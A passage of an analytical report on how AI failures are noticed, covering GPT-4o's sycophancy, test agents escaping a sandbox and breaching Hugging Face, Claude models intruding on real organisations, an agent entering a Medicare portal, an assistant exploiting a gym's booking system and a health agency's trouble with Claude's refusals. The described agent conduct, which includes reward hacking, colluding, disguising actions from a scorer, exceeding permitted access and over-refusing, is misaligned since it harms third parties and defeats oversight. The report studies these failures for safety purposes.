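Gaps in knowledge persisted most consistently, such as the radiology cases that most models misjudged in every setup. A developer that finds such a gap in hosted traffic can expect it elsewhere, which supports the optimists. Choices about what to do, such as whether to refuse, use a tool or escalate, changed most. These changes support the critics and matter most where a model has tools or its advice leads to action.

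The division has exceptions. Good evidence removed most of the radiology errors, and the choice not to concede in Payne's games never changed. Most of the experiments on tools and training used models much smaller or older than those companies now sell to governments. Larger models might refuse more consistently, or they might be more prone to misalignment after narrow training, as the two affected models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* were.

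## Incidents and where they were first noticed

Researchers in the experiments chose what to change and knew what to look for, but a real incident can be studied only after someone notices it. In the best-documented recent cases, the developer ran the systems itself and could have read everything its models did. Even so, consumer chat revealed only one of these failures, and the most serious one came to light only through an outside victim.

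### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that tests before release looked good and that the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

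The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The GPT‑4o sycophancy incident gives the strongest support of all these incidents for learning from hosted traffic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and two days of their use revealed a fault that earlier checks had missed. OpenAI thinks several training changes combined to cause it, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Because the fault came from training, a copy of this version on a closed network would probably have flattered its users too.

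An institution with a few thousand users might have taken much longer to notice the problem, since the people in OpenAI's small trial had liked the model. It also could not have gone back to the old version in a day unless it had kept a copy.

However, this fault was common and easy to see. OpenAI also says it was slow to recognize how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, even though those conversations were on its own servers.

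### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent tries to exploit flaws in software inside a sealed environment. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Some of the agents escaped the environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

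Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat. METR thinks they joined the attack mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

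OpenAI's incident report shows that the company had several chances to stop this earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents that could not get files they needed began leaving one another messages | Pieced this together only in its later investigation |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the messages, and saw agents going online without permission | Leaders of incident response still did not grasp the significance in early July |
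| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert followed the crash of a shared service that agents had taken over | Took the service offline, tightened access and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
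| 19–20 July | An alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network | Investigated, found Hugging Face credentials and made the connection |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights the last step, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already done so while responding to the break-in. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (iTnews) cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed the break-in only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it.

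OpenAI had been monitoring its models' written reasoning for some time, mostly when its own staff used them for coding and much less in research tests. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

### Incidents that turned up in old records

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found six runs, from three incidents, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. The earliest dated from April.

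Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but this was false because of a misunderstanding with the partner that supplied the environment. The three models reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. A newer internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this progression somewhat encouraging but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

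Mythos 5 did harm after mistaking the real internet for a test, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness. An agent on a military network could make the same mistake if the military used the same software for exercises and live operations, though nobody seems to have reported a case.

Two of the three organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In the Mythos 5 incident, a public software registry automatically removed the malicious package the model had published, but 15 real systems had already run it.

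Meta and Google had similar cases. In August, Meta reported that one of its models had hacked into another company's systems during a security test, after a setup error gave it internet access, according to NDTV Profit's *'Utterly Unacceptable'*. The Ukrainian site bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a test in May. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April. Neither article reports who noticed the problem first.

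### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching Australian spending on medical care as part of a test. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened both public and non-public files. The agent was running without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI and the Australian government say they have found no evidence that it reached patients' records.

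Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the breach. OpenAI had started the review partly because of the Hugging Face case, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*.

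OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It emailed an address for security tips from the public, and staff saw the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The agency had apparently not detected it on its own, and the government said an inquiry would examine why.

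### Who noticed first

The table adds three cases from outside the developers' laboratories. The first is the CDC's trouble with Claude's refusals. In the second, an Australian man told OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to book him a gym session, and the assistant exploited a flaw in the gym's booking system, according to Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026). A warning from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, explained that the assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and could not undo the removal. The third is a A$439,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department, which contained numerous AI-generated errors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

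| Case | Where the failure appeared | Who noticed first | Time before the developer knew | Had consumer chat shown it before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Consumer chat | Some expert testers sensed it; users and OpenAI's monitoring made it clear | 2 days after full release | It first became clear there |
| Hugging Face | Hacking test at OpenAI | Hugging Face | 9 days after the break-in began | Only milder forms of cheating |
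| Anthropic's three incidents | Hacking tests with a partner | Anthropic, in old records | Up to about 3 months | No known report |
| Meta | Security test | Unclear | Unclear | No known report |
| Google | Security test | Unclear | Unclear | No known report |
| Medicare portal | Research task in an OpenAI test | OpenAI, in old records | About 54 days | No known report |
| Gym booking | A user's personal agent | Unclear; ABC News made it public | Unclear | No known report |
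| CDC refusals | Commercial model at a health agency | The agency | Unclear | Yes, chat users also meet refusals |
| Deloitte report | Consultancy work for a government | Unclear; officials discussed it at a Senate hearing | Unclear | Yes, chatbots also make factual errors |

### Long tasks and short chats

All the break-ins happened while agents were using tools on their own, which seems to have mattered, judging by the Hugging Face records. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the improvised message board when it let them reason for longer, and it let some reason for far longer than its products allow.

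Impossible tasks mattered too. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In a chat, a model that can't do what the user wants will usually admit it or make something up, and then its turn ends, while an agent with hours left can keep looking for another way.

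But in the OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google tests, the developers had asked the models to practise hacking, so they are poor evidence of how often an agent doing office work would break into anything. The Medicare and gym cases are more relevant, because someone had given the agent an everyday task and it went past a limit to finish it. Similar cases could also occur in hosted traffic, where many agents look things up and make bookings.

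Some failures do not fit the pattern. GPT-4o flattered people in ordinary conversation, and neither the CDC's refusals nor the errors in Deloitte's report required an agent to act alone for hours. For an intelligence analyst who uses a model only to summarize documents, those failures are a greater risk than a break-in.

Before the Hugging Face attack, ChatGPT had shown a milder form of the behavior behind it, since its calculator hacking was also reward hacking. After the attack, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their environment's limits, and that such behavior had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. This fits the common-cause argument, since training seems to have encouraged cheating in both settings. A careful reader of ChatGPT logs could have predicted that agents would cheat, but would have found it much harder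 to predict that hundreds of them would cooperate to attack another company.

Hosted agents may also make the underlying model look safer than it is. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with its products' instructions and surrounding software. If a 100-fold reduction held elsewhere, something a model did once in 1,000 tasks without them would appear only once in 100,000 hosted tasks. A customer that installed the model with its own short instructions might get the higher rate. Anthropic likewise says that its standard safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. Both companies want customers to trust their products, and OpenAI measured the reduction only on a hacking test, but a customer could check the claim by running the same tasks with and without the safeguards.

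The training records also show that OpenAI's models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. An agent on an air-gapped network might regularly meet tasks that it can't finish in the usual way. It is unknown whether it would respond as OpenAI's research model did. An institution could test this with little effort by giving its agent impossible tasks in a copy of the network and watching what it does.

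### Logs that nobody was reading

OpenAI and Anthropic had records of everything that went wrong in their tests. Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. It found all three of its incidents within about a day, although the oldest had been there since the spring.

OpenAI's problem was different, because its staff did look at the alerts. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs. Staff treated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July as security faults in a test and fixed the faults without asking why so many agents were cooperating. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

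Logs can also mislead their readers. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised what it was doing, though always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool people. But an automated monitor that reads the same transcript might be fooled too.

These delays do not prove that developers would be as slow to notice faults in customers' traffic. OpenAI was watching ChatGPT closely after the GPT-4o release, whereas its research tests got much less attention. Still, finding the fault in two days depended on very many people being able to see it, and an agent that quietly opens files on a government website draws no complaints unless the government notices.

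Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. Its announcement helped OpenAI find the cause, and OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic's search. These events also led to the review that uncovered the Medicare breach. Several of these incidents might still be unknown if an outside company had not noticed the intrusion and announced it. On a classified network, the victim of a similar break-in might be another office of the same agency that is not free to announce it, and only the customer could go back through the logs.

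### Failures inside institutions

Lawyers, officials and politicians brought most of the institutional cases to light, for their own reasons. The CDC's trouble with refused prompts became public through a lawsuit about something else. Officials discussed the Deloitte errors at a Senate hearing, when the Department of Finance was already reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier. Australians learned of the Medicare breach when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters about it.

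These channels work best for civilian government, and even there they may show only that nobody is checking. An Australian health department briefing from February 2026 said that AI medical scribes, which draft notes of consultations, fell outside the regulatory framework it described and had "little oversight". The briefing was released through a freedom of information request (Australian Department of Health, *FOI 26-3154*, 2026). It covers the rules and does not count errors. A doctor who corrects a scribe's mistake before signing the note may have no reason to tell anyone.

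Courts have a better built-in check because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up the precedents cited in a brief and tell the judge if a chatbot invented one. Such an error is therefore much more likely to become public than an equally bad one in an internal memo, whichever model made it.

The military does not appear to have published how often the AI it used against Iran was wrong. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and made no statement about their status. A presidential memorandum in June called for military AI to be reliable but did not name an office to ensure it. They also cite a test in which leading models made things up on 27% to 85% of short factual questions. The questions were not military, and an analyst may be working from documents that make errors less likely. But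 with rates this high on general questions, it is more likely that the military's AI made errors that were kept secret than that it made none.

### What case reports leave out

None of these cases gives a failure rate for ordinary use. Anthropic's review comes closest, with six breaches in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but every run was a hacking test in which the model had safeguards missing. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs but has not published how many went wrong in a comparable way. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators to have enough access to learn, among other things, how often similar incidents occurred during training. That count would be more useful for forecasting than another detailed account of a single break-in.

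The cases that become public are also unusual, since a break-in at a well-known company makes news and a wrong date in a shipping record does not. The cluster of disclosures in July and August 2026 partly reflects when companies began to search, as some of the incidents had happened months before. Companies also decide how much outsiders may examine. OpenAI set the dates that METR could study, which left out the warning signs in May, and it could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editorial judgments.

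A lack of public reports from secret networks is even weaker evidence that few failures occurred. Suppose each serious failure on a network has a 1% chance of becoming public. If the public has heard of none, the rule of three implies there could still have been up to about 300, because the chance of 300 failures all staying secret is about 5%. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, hearing of none would make five or more failures unlikely. Nobody outside knows the real chance for a classified network, but it is probably much closer to 1%. An agency could raise it without revealing secrets by agreeing to publish each year how many serious AI errors its staff had recorded and how many pieces of work they had checked.
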